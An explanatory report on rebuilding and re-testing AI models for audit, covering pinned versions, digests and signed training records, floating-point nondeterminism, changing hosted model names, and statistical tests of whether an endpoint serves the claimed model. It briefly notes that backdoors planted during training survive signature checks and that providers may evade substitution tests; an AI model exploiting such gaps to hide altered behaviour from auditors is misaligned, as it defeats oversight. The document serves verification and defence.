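# Rebuilding and re-testing an AI model for audit: pinned versions and attested lineage

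## What must be pinned for an audit to be repeated

An audit of an AI model examines what the model can do or how safely it behaves, and is usually done by someone outside the company that built it. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are sets of tasks for the model with a rule for scoring its replies. Anyone who wants to repeat the audit later has to establish which model the auditor tested, get hold of it again and run the same test. Consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's notice of its January 2026 draft guidance.

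An invented case shows the difficulty. In March a developer reports that its chat model refused 96% of 1,000 harmful requests. In November an auditor sends the same requests to a model of the same name and counts 91%. The developer may have overstated the figure, or changed the model over the summer. It is also possible that both numbers are right and that the two parties ran different tests without knowing it. To find out, the auditor needs seven things as they stood in March:

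- the weights, which are the numbers that training produced;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that the model reads and writes;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation;
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each next token;
- the serving software that runs the weights, and the hardware under it;
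- the test set;
- the scoring code, including any second model that acts as judge.

The artifact under audit consists of the weights, the tokenizer, and their configuration files. Everything else on the list is a test condition, and changing it can alter the result even if the artifact stays the same.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much sampling settings matter by sending 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Temperature sets how readily a model departs from its most probable next token; the seed is the starting number for its random draws. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received a different verdict (refused, partly answered or complied) in at least one of the 20 runs. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the seed should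 make no difference, yet the verdict still changed for 5% to 12% of the prompts. Part of that variation came from the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose verdict changed was 32% with one language model as judge and 27.3% with another.

The flip rate can be high even when the total score changes little, because one dissenting run in 20 is enough to count a prompt as flipped, and flips in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. Larsen's numbers are most relevant to disputes about single prompts, where one side has a transcript of the model complying and the other has one of it refusing.

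Differences in serving software can make an audit even harder to repeat. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which nine countries and the European Union belong. It warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One provider may quantise the weights, storing them with fewer bits to save memory. Another may make a mistake in the chat template, the pattern of markers that separates one speaker's words from the next. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, exact version of the evaluation code, inference settings, prompt templates, scoring configuration and whether safeguards were on. It also asks them to keep complete logs of both the model and the judge,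 and to number each edition of an evaluation so that every result can be traced to the edition that produced it.

The Network suggests checking for a faulty set-up by comparing a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This is sound for routine testing, but it does not help in the November dispute, which is about the gap between the two scores. An auditor who cannot reconstruct the March conditions cannot tell a faulty set-up from a false claim.

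### Digests, signatures and attestations

Pinning means referring to each ingredient by an identifier that can only mean one exact version. A model's name is not enough, because the developer can change the weights and keep the name. The usual pin is a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. If the developer published the digest of its weights in March, an auditor who receives a weights file from the developer in November can compute its digest and compare the two.

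Nobody can recover a file from its digest, so a pin is of little use once the last copy of the file is gone. Comparing digests can also be stricter than an auditor wants, because the same weights saved in another file format have a different digest. But a digest can pin a file without revealing it. The Network notes that keeping test questions private lowers the risk that models train on them. A tester who publishes only the digest of a private test set can still prove later that the questions have not changed.

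A digest does not show who created it, so the developer adds a digital signature, made with a secret key, that anyone can check with the matching public key. The check confirms that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but not what the signer meant by signing them. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a specification for recording how software was built, points out that a bare signature might mean that the signer produced the file or that someone found it fit for a purpose, and that signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning.

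An attestation includes the signer's claims about an artifact in the signed message. In SLSA's model, the subject identifies the artifact, usually by digest, and the predicate contains the claims. In the invented case, the subject would be the digest of the March weights, and the predicate might record that the developer trained them on a named dataset with a named version of its code. A predicate can also link to other artifacts. If those have attestations too, an auditor can follow the links from a fine-tuned model (one adapted by further training) back to the model and data it came from.

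The signature on an attestation shows who made the statement, but a developer can sign a false one. The auditor still gains a precise claim about one identified file, with a name attached. SLSA warns against confusing this with remote attestation, in which computer hardware signs a report about the software running on it. Remote attestation requires the auditor to trust the maker of the chip, whereas an ordinary software attestation requires trust in the organisation that signed it.

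### What a training record contains

Lineage is the record of the data, code, settings, software and earlier models used to make an artifact. In a post on its security blog, Google compared training a model to building ordinary software, with the training data as a dependency, a component brought in from elsewhere. Google argued that inspecting a finished model is not enough to determine whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it, so a user who wants to know has to ask how the model was made.

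*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) breaks that question into six kinds of training claim. The right-hand column below adds what an auditor could do with each.

| Claim | What the developer records | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset identifiers, versions or digests; sampling policies | Search the training data for the test questions, if the data still exist |
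| Code | Training scripts, configuration, commits (exact code versions) | Read the procedure that ran |
| Environment | Exact package lists, digest of the container image (the packaged software environment), library versions | Reinstall the same software |
| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, random seeds | Set up the same run |
| Hardware | Accelerator type, driver and toolchain versions | Choose machines whose arithmetic may agree |
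| Run record | Start and end times, checksum of the logs, digests of the output files | Connect the account to the file under audit |

The developer signs these claims and binds them to the artifact's digest, so that nobody can present them with a different model. Without the output digests in the run record, the other five claims could accurately describe a training run that produced another model.

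Tan and colleagues mark the hyperparameters and hardware details as "hashed", which means the record holds digests instead of the values. This protects trade secrets and lets an auditor confirm values that the developer discloses later. But an auditor needs the values themselves to repeat the training, and can't get them from the digests.

Tan and colleagues' paper is a position paper with planned experiments but no measurements yet. It proposes an automatic gate that checks the claims before a model enters a trusted system, then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. They assume that provenance (their word for lineage) may be missing or forged, so the gate has to handle both cases. They also concede that an intact file can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare input sets off. A matching digest shows that nobody swapped the file after the developer signed it, but it can't reveal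 a backdoor added during training.

### Re-evaluation and rebuild

An auditor who wants to "reproduce" a model's results may be trying to do either of two things, and each requires different evidence. People often speak of them as one task.

Re-evaluation means running an evaluation again on the same artifact. It requires a kept copy of the weights, a digest to identify them and the conditions of the original test. It does not require the training data or training code. The dispute over 96% and 91% is a matter of re-evaluation. If the developer still has the March weights and lets the auditor use them, the auditor can rerun the March test.

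A rebuild means producing the artifact again from its recorded lineage. An auditor might attempt one because the original is gone, or because they doubt that the developer made the model as claimed. Suppose the auditor tests the March weights and gets exactly 96%, but suspects that the developer trained the model on the test requests. The Network cautions that models trained on the contents of a benchmark may score higher than they would on unseen questions. Re-evaluation cannot settle this, because it will return the same 96% each time. The auditor has to look at the data and, if they doubt that the declared data are the real data, check whether training on them produces these weights.

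Rebuilding the invented model takes a whole training run, which is far more computation than the 1,000 replies needed to re-evaluate it. Replay takes less computation than a full rebuild because it repeats only one or more recorded training steps and compares the result with the record. It starts from a checkpoint, the saved state of the run at one step. Besides the weights, the checkpoint must hold the internal state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the state of the random-number generator and the run's position in the data.

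How closely a rebuild must match the original depends on why someone wants it. If the original is lost, test results from a rebuild with slightly different weights are good evidence about the training recipe but weaker evidence about the model people actually used. If the developer's honesty is in question, a near match doesn't settle it, because rounding and tampering can both produce small differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to approximate verification methods, arguing that they could miss a backdoor because a few data points are enough to plant one.

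### Why the same recipe can give different weights

An honest developer who repeats a training recipe exactly will often get different weights, because computers round after almost every operation, and this can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000.4, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. In a demonstration from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a script adds eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different answers.

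Language models mostly compute long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many small cores and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip, so two kinds of GPU may round differently on the same inputs. Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some hardware computes a × b + c in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. On the four-digit machine, 1.001 × 1.001 − 1.002 comes to 0.000001 the first way and zero the second. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them. The same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. With conventional software, changing the number of machines also changes the order of the training data.

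Training can magnify such differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes two models trained identically, except that one started with a single weight changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The models ended up substantially different, and in repeated trials this change caused as much variation between models as the other sources of randomness did. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly after the early phase. A run restarted from a late checkpoint should therefore diverge less than one started from scratch, though any difference changes the digest.

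Rounding also affects re-evaluation, even when the weights are fixed. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The results varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. In one example, the probabilities of the next word were 46.65% for "have" and 46.64% for "know" in one run, but "know" was more likely in the other, and a single different word can change everything that follows.

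That run used BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI work. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on those problems fell to zero. The variation was only about one point for the same model on a different mathematics benchmark in BF16, and under two points for the models that do not write long reasoning. Rounding alone would poorly explain a five-point gap on 1,000 short refusals.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order of the sums to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation and disputes it. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. They say the usual cause is batch size. A busy server groups more requests together, which changes how the GPU divides its sums, so a user's answer depends on how many other people are using the service. An auditor who runs the model on a private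 machine can fix the batch size, whereas no record could pin the order in which threads run.

Doing so gives determinism, meaning the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Donaghy and colleagues define a stronger property, bitwise reproducibility, as getting exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Common tools guarantee at most determinism. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, states that completely reproducible results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms. NVIDIA's description of the options for one of its summation routines distinguishes run-to-run determinism on a single GPU from agreement between GPUs. Its documentation for basic linear algebra likewise does not guarantee identical bits from GPUs of different architectures. Agreement across hardware requires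 software written for the purpose, such as the library behind the Open-1B model.

An auditor repeating a test can look for either identical output or statistical agreement. *DiFR* (2025) explains that checking is simple if the model, serving software and device type are all fixed and the software removes the effect of batch size. The auditor then runs the model once more and sees whether the output is identical. Real deployments often mix software and GPU types, and in those cases the comparison has to be statistical. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with random sampling, reported as a mean with error bars. The March score would then count as confirmed if it fell within the range of the repeated runs.

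### Four questions for any case

How far an auditor can get with a particular model depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Which artifact was running?** A digest published in March would identify the weights in the invented case. The model's name would not.
2. **Does it still exist, and can the auditor use it?** The developer may have deleted the weights, or may hold them and refuse access.
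3. **Can the auditor run the same test on it?** This takes the original prompts, settings, software and judge, together with either matching hardware or enough repeated runs to measure the noise.
4. **Can anyone check the account of its making?** A signed lineage identifies who vouches for the account. Checking it independently takes the data, the code and a replay exact enough that a mismatch cannot be put down to rounding.

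## Hosted models whose behaviour changes under the same name

Many auditors of commercial models never have access to the weights. They send prompts to the provider's servers through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another) and get text back. Each request contains a model name, but nobody outside the provider can compute a digest of the file behind it. The auditor's knowledge of the artifact therefore depends on what the name means, and providers use names in different ways.

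### Aliases, snapshots and routers

A snapshot name refers to one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. Some product names are neither, because the service routes each request to one of several models.

OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias for a model currently in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records its release on 5 May 2026 and new versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Someone who tested `chat-latest` in July and again in September tested two different versions, and the changelog lists no other name for requesting the July one. By contrast, when OpenAI moved the name `gpt-realtime-mini`, which refers to a small voice model, to a newer snapshot in January 2026, it told customers which dated name would still reach the old one.

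Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that from the 4.6 generation on, each undated model name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, is a snapshot whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. It calls the belief that these names are aliases a common misconception. For earlier models, the undated name was an alias, which in 2025 Anthropic typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

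The status of `gpt-6-astra` is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's documentation page, explains that snapshots let a customer lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists is this undated name. If OpenAI later adds a dated version and moves the undated name to it, audit records that mention only `gpt-6-astra` will be ambiguous. Google advises most developers to use "stable" names for its Gemini models, but says only that these models "usually don't change".

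Routing makes it even harder to know which model a name refers to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users got a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. OpenAI continued to train the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. The same prompt could therefore reach a different model a month later, even if neither model had changed.

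A platform may also substitute another model for a retired one. Databricks, which offers other companies' models on its data platform, may temporarily redirect requests for a retired model to a replacement if the model's maker gave less than 30 days' notice of the retirement. The replacement must cost the same and be backwards compatible. This keeps customers' software running, but an auditor whose requests are redirected is testing a different model.

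### Retirement and preserved weights

A snapshot is useful to an outside auditor only while someone serves it. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* both set minimum notice periods.

| Provider | Names that can move | Names meant to stay fixed | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Aliases such as `chat-latest` | Dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialised variants; previews may get about 2 weeks |
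| Anthropic | Undated aliases of models before the 4.6 generation | Dated names, and all names from 4.6 on | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google | "Latest" names, which Google moves with 2 weeks' notice | Stable names | At least 2 weeks for previews |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. Its schedule gives GPT-4.1 only three months between notice on 14 October 2026 and shutdown on 14 January 2027, and doesn't state a reason. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the snapshot's name. Anyone who wanted to dispute a published result about that model had to do so within the year or find a partner platform that still served it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates.

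Providers also retire services that tests depend on. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals platform, where customers ran and scored evaluations, and for reusable prompts stored on its servers. An auditor who kept the only copy of a grader or system prompt there would lose part of the test, even if the model remained available.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models deployed for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's reasons include studying past models and possibly making them available again.

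Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not cover auditors' use of them. The company acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of access for ongoing and comparative studies, but says the cost of public access grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitment and said the main work remaining was to provide practical access to older models.

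One exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but left available to paying users of its chat service, and to API users on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* contains no similar commitment for other models. Some developers may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

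Even if Anthropic let an auditor use a retired model in 2028, the auditor would still need the old system prompt, safety filters and serving software to repeat the test. The commitment also doesn't mention publishing digests, so the auditor would have to take Anthropic's word that the weights were the same ones it had served before.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure change under a fixed name, and it shows how much the measured change depends on the scoring. The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same prompts. This direct comparison was possible because OpenAI still served both versions as dated snapshots.

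In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions about whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The share of its answers to 50 easy programming problems that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of 100 sensitive questions that it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. They found that the March version almost always replied "prime" and the June version almost always replied "composite". On such a test, that change lowers a model's score from nearly full marks to nearly zero, even if neither version can determine whether a number is prime.

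Chen and colleagues then used equal numbers of primes and composites, and reported a fall from 84% in March to 51% in June. Guessing would give about 50%. The March figure is well above that, so the two re-tests support different conclusions about how capable the older model had been.

The programming result had a similar weakness. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, so its answers failed when the scorer ran the whole reply. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. The marks were still a problem for customers whose software ran the replies directly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of capability, and an auditor can't tell which has occurred from a score that mixes the two.

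### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Chen and colleagues compared different model versions. Output can also change while the weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's customers received poor replies, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes to three overlapping faults in the company's serving infrastructure.

From 5 August, one fault misrouted about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version of the service that could accept much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share on 29 August, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request reached the wrong server was likely to have follow-up questions sent there too.

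These shares limit how far the fault could have moved an audit score. If 0.8% of 1,000 independent requests went to the wrong server, the score could change by at most 0.8 points, which an auditor would probably not notice. At 16%, the limit would be 16 points. In tests of long conversations, the score could have moved by more than these limits because of the sticky routing.

An incorrect setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused another fault. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect customers using Claude through other companies' platforms.

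The remaining fault had a longer history. To choose each token, the server ranks the candidates by probability and picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic's TPU servers spread this work over many chips. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the server sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround for requests at temperature zero in December 2024.

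In late August 2025 they deployed new sampling code meant to fix the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had masked a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

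Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and saw reports consistent with it on Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then switched to an exact method, which may also slightly change which unlikely tokens can be sampled. An auditor who tested the same snapshot in July, late August and October could therefore have tested it with three versions of the sampling code.

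Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, a practice that would have given it a better chance of catching the misrouting.

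In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the serving software, without changing the weights. In September it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers to rerun evaluations that used images. Anthropic now states in its documentation that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic can cause minor differences in behaviour under a fixed model name. An auditor whose scores change on a snapshot should therefore ask what changed on the server before accusing the provider of replacing the model.

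### Server load at temperature zero

A server that is working correctly can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, because the batch size changes with the load, which an outside auditor can't control. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines engineers as saying that this variation occurs on CPUs and TPUs as well as GPUs.

In a September 2025 experiment, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

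The engineers then rewrote the relevant routines so that each sum followed the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The fixed order slowed the software because it could no longer divide the work in the fastest way. In a separate trial with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version, about 60% longer.

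Developers of open serving software soon adopted the method. In September 2025, the team behind SGLang, one such program, reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its deterministic mode. vLLM, another widely used program, added a batch-invariant mode later that year. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes limiting the slowdown to requests that need deterministic output. The server generates tokens by the usual fast method, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape, and discards any that don't match.

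A slowdown of a third or even 60% hardly matters to an auditor running 1,000 prompts on a private machine, but a provider with millions of users would have to buy more hardware to compensate. A provider could turn on the deterministic mode for audit traffic alone, but the audit would then test a configuration that ordinary users do not get.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also removed the temperature control from some of their models. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature. Anthropic rejects non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models, and from API version 2026-10-21 it rejects the setting for every model. An auditor repeating an older temperature-zero test therefore has to use an earlier API version. With the newest models, auditors have to treat every reply as a random draw and estimate how much variation to expect.

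### How far two runs can differ

Suppose a model takes a test of 500 questions. On each of 400 questions, it is either always right or always wrong. On each of the other 100, it is equally likely to be right or wrong on every run, independently of its other answers. How much will its score vary between runs if nothing about the model or the server changes?

Only the 100 uncertain questions contribute variation. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so together they have a variance of 25. The standard deviation is the square root of that, or 5 questions, which is 1 percentage point on a test of 500.

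The difference between two runs' scores includes the random variation of both. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points. If the model hasn't changed, 95% of differences will fall within 1.96 times that, or about 2.8 points either way. A change from 80% one day to 82% the next is within that range, so it doesn't indicate that the model has changed.

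Averaging repeated runs narrows the range. With ten runs in March and ten in November, the 95% limit for the difference between the averages falls to 2.8 / √10, or about 0.9 points.

A common shortcut treats all 500 results as independent draws with the same chance of success, which gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points at a score of 80%. That figure describes how much the score might vary with a fresh set of 500 similar questions. It overstates the noise in a rerun of the same questions, so an auditor who used it would dismiss real changes.

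The calculation also applies to the invented dispute over refusal rates of 96% and 91%. Even if the model had a 50% chance of refusing each of the 1,000 requests, the 95% limit for the difference between two runs would be 4.4 points. At refusal rates above 90%, the limit must be much lower. Independent random variation is therefore unlikely to explain a five-point gap, but a server fault that affected many replies at once could.

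### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A total score can stay the same even when the model has changed. This happens if, for example, the replacement gets 20 questions wrong that the original always got right, and gets 20 others right that the original always got wrong. Comparing the replies themselves is more informative than comparing totals.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt from a reference copy of the model and several from the endpoint (the address on a server that answers requests for a model), then uses a statistical test to check whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution.

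The test needs a measure of similarity between two replies, and a simple one counts the positions at which they have the same character. The squared distance between sets A and B is

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, "yes" and "no", and similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reference model replies "yes" 90% of the time and the endpoint 50%. The probability of a match is 0.82 for two replies from the reference model, 0.50 for two from the endpoint, and 0.50 for one from each. The squared distance is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. For identical models it would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

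To check whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the claim that the endpoint matches the reference.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on models altered in several ways, for example by quantising the weights. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the method had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that were distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

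Such a result doesn't show the cause. A provider may have quantised the model, changed the sampling settings or made a mistake in the chat template. The result also doesn't mean that the endpoint is less safe, since the wording of replies can change while the refusal rate stays the same, so the auditor still has to rerun the relevant evaluation.

Auditors of closed models also lack a reference copy. They can save a set of replies in March and compare it with new replies in November. This tests whether the model has changed since March, but it cannot show that the March model was the one the developer described. Auditors have to collect the first set before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

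Partial substitution is especially hard to detect. If a provider sends a tenth of its traffic to another model, the squared distance is a hundredth of what full replacement would give. If it sends 0.8%, the share affected early in Anthropic's misrouting, the squared distance is less than one part in 15,000 of the full-replacement value. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests using only the text of replies are weak against subtle changes and providers that try to avoid detection.

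Log probabilities, the numbers the server uses to draw each token, contain much more information than the chosen words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) request a single token many times and compare the average log probabilities over time. They report that this can detect one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities, so its auditors have only its replies unless OpenAI offers hardware proof of which model ran.

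## Signing models and their training records: OpenSSF Model Signing and Atlas

An auditor who receives a model's files, rather than just replies from a server, needs a trustworthy digest to check them against. A digest on the developer's download page is weak evidence, because anyone who breaks into the site can replace both the model and the digest. If the developer signs the digest, the attacker also needs the developer's secret key to sign the replacement.

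OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard way of doing this. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They noted that model hubs, the websites where developers share models, gave users no indication of whether an uploaded model was the one its makers had meant to produce.

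### How signing and checking work

Suppose the developer in the invented case signs its March model, which consists of two files of weights, a tokenizer and a configuration file. The format that Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe leads to five steps:

1. The signing program computes a digest for each of the four files.
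2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. If the developer uses Sigstore, a signing service for open software, the program also enters the signature in a public log.
5. After downloading the model, the auditor runs a program that checks the signature, recomputes the four digests and compares them with the manifest. The check fails if any of them differs.

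The manifest ties the files together. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine the March weights with a tokenizer from another of its models, and every signature would still be valid.

Computing the digests takes little time. According to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, the software signed a 14-gigabyte model in 2.1 seconds and verified it in 1.8. At that rate, signing a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half minutes. Such delays are acceptable for an auditor who checks a model once, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that they are impractical for companies that verify large models at every stage of their work, and proposes computing the digests on GPUs.

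With Sigstore, the developer doesn't have to guard a secret key for years. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the person or training program that signs the model first proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore issues that identity a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into the public log, and the developer publishes proof of the entry alongside the model. With this proof, an auditor can check the signature even after the certificate expires. The company can also watch the log for models that a rogue employee signs in its name.

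OMS also accepts ordinary keys, without a log entry. The entry would be valuable in the March dispute because a developer with an ordinary key could sign different weights in November and claim to have signed them in March. The auditor could prevent this by requiring an entry from March in a log that allows additions but no changes. Even then, the entry would not prove that the company's servers were running those weights.

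The auditor also has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under another name. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models, for example, specify the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service.

A valid signature shows who signed the files, but not how the signer obtained them. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows NVIDIA's online catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The page has a "Signed Models" badge, and users check signatures in the catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature is therefore evidence that NVIDIA published this copy, but not a statement by Meta.

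NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature can't reveal changes made between the end of training and signing. For this reason, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. CoSAI also acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

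### Adding a record of training

OMS writes its manifest in the in-toto format, which other tools use for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject and a predicate, like an attestation in SLSA's model. A basic OMS signature covers only the list of files. A developer who wants to record how it made the files can sign another statement about the same file digests, with the training data, code and settings in the predicate.

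SLSA grades such records by how hard they are to forge. At build level 1, a record exists but needs no signature. At level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the developer's build steps. The model-signing project has shown how to generate SLSA records for models with two outside services, GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. If a company trains a model on its own machines with its own build service, levels 2 and 3 give an outsider weaker evidence, because the company under audit still controls the signer.

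CoSAI proposes signed claims about a model's identity, how it was made, and its properties. Each claim includes the name of whoever makes it. The table applies these claims to the invented case.

| Claim | Example | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The March model has these digests | Recompute the digests |
| Provenance | The developer made it from this dataset with this code | Inspect the inputs and repeat some or all of the training |
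| Property | It refused 96% of the 1,000 test requests | Run the test again |

CoSAI says the same methods can work for datasets once the software is ready. A model's record could then refer to a signed dataset by its digest. CoSAI expects organisations to start by signing individual models, then link each model's signature to those of the models and datasets that model depends on, and finally add detailed records that software can check automatically. A company at the last stage could block any model whose record lists data the company does not trust.

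In June 2025, the OMS format had a place for extra information, but the software did not yet support it. Maruseac and colleagues hoped to add training data sources, hardware and compliance details, among other things. Sigstore likewise described provenance for training as a future step. An auditor who verifies an ordinary OMS signature today should therefore not expect it to come with a training record.

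### When a signed record is false

If the developer trained the March model on the test requests and left them out of its signed training record, the signature would still be valid. This is the main objection to relying on attestations in an audit, and CoSAI's scheme accepts this limitation. Under the scheme, users decide whether they trust the signer, believe the signer's claims if they do, and reduce that trust if a claim turns out to be false. The prospect of losing trust gives developers a reason to be honest, but only if someone can discover the falsehood.

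A record can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Later items in a chain often had a definite licence anyway. For example, Facebook's image model `convnext-base-224` is labelled Apache 2.0, although its training dataset, ImageNet-1K, declares no licence. Signing the label would protect it from alteration, but would not give the publisher any rights it lacked.

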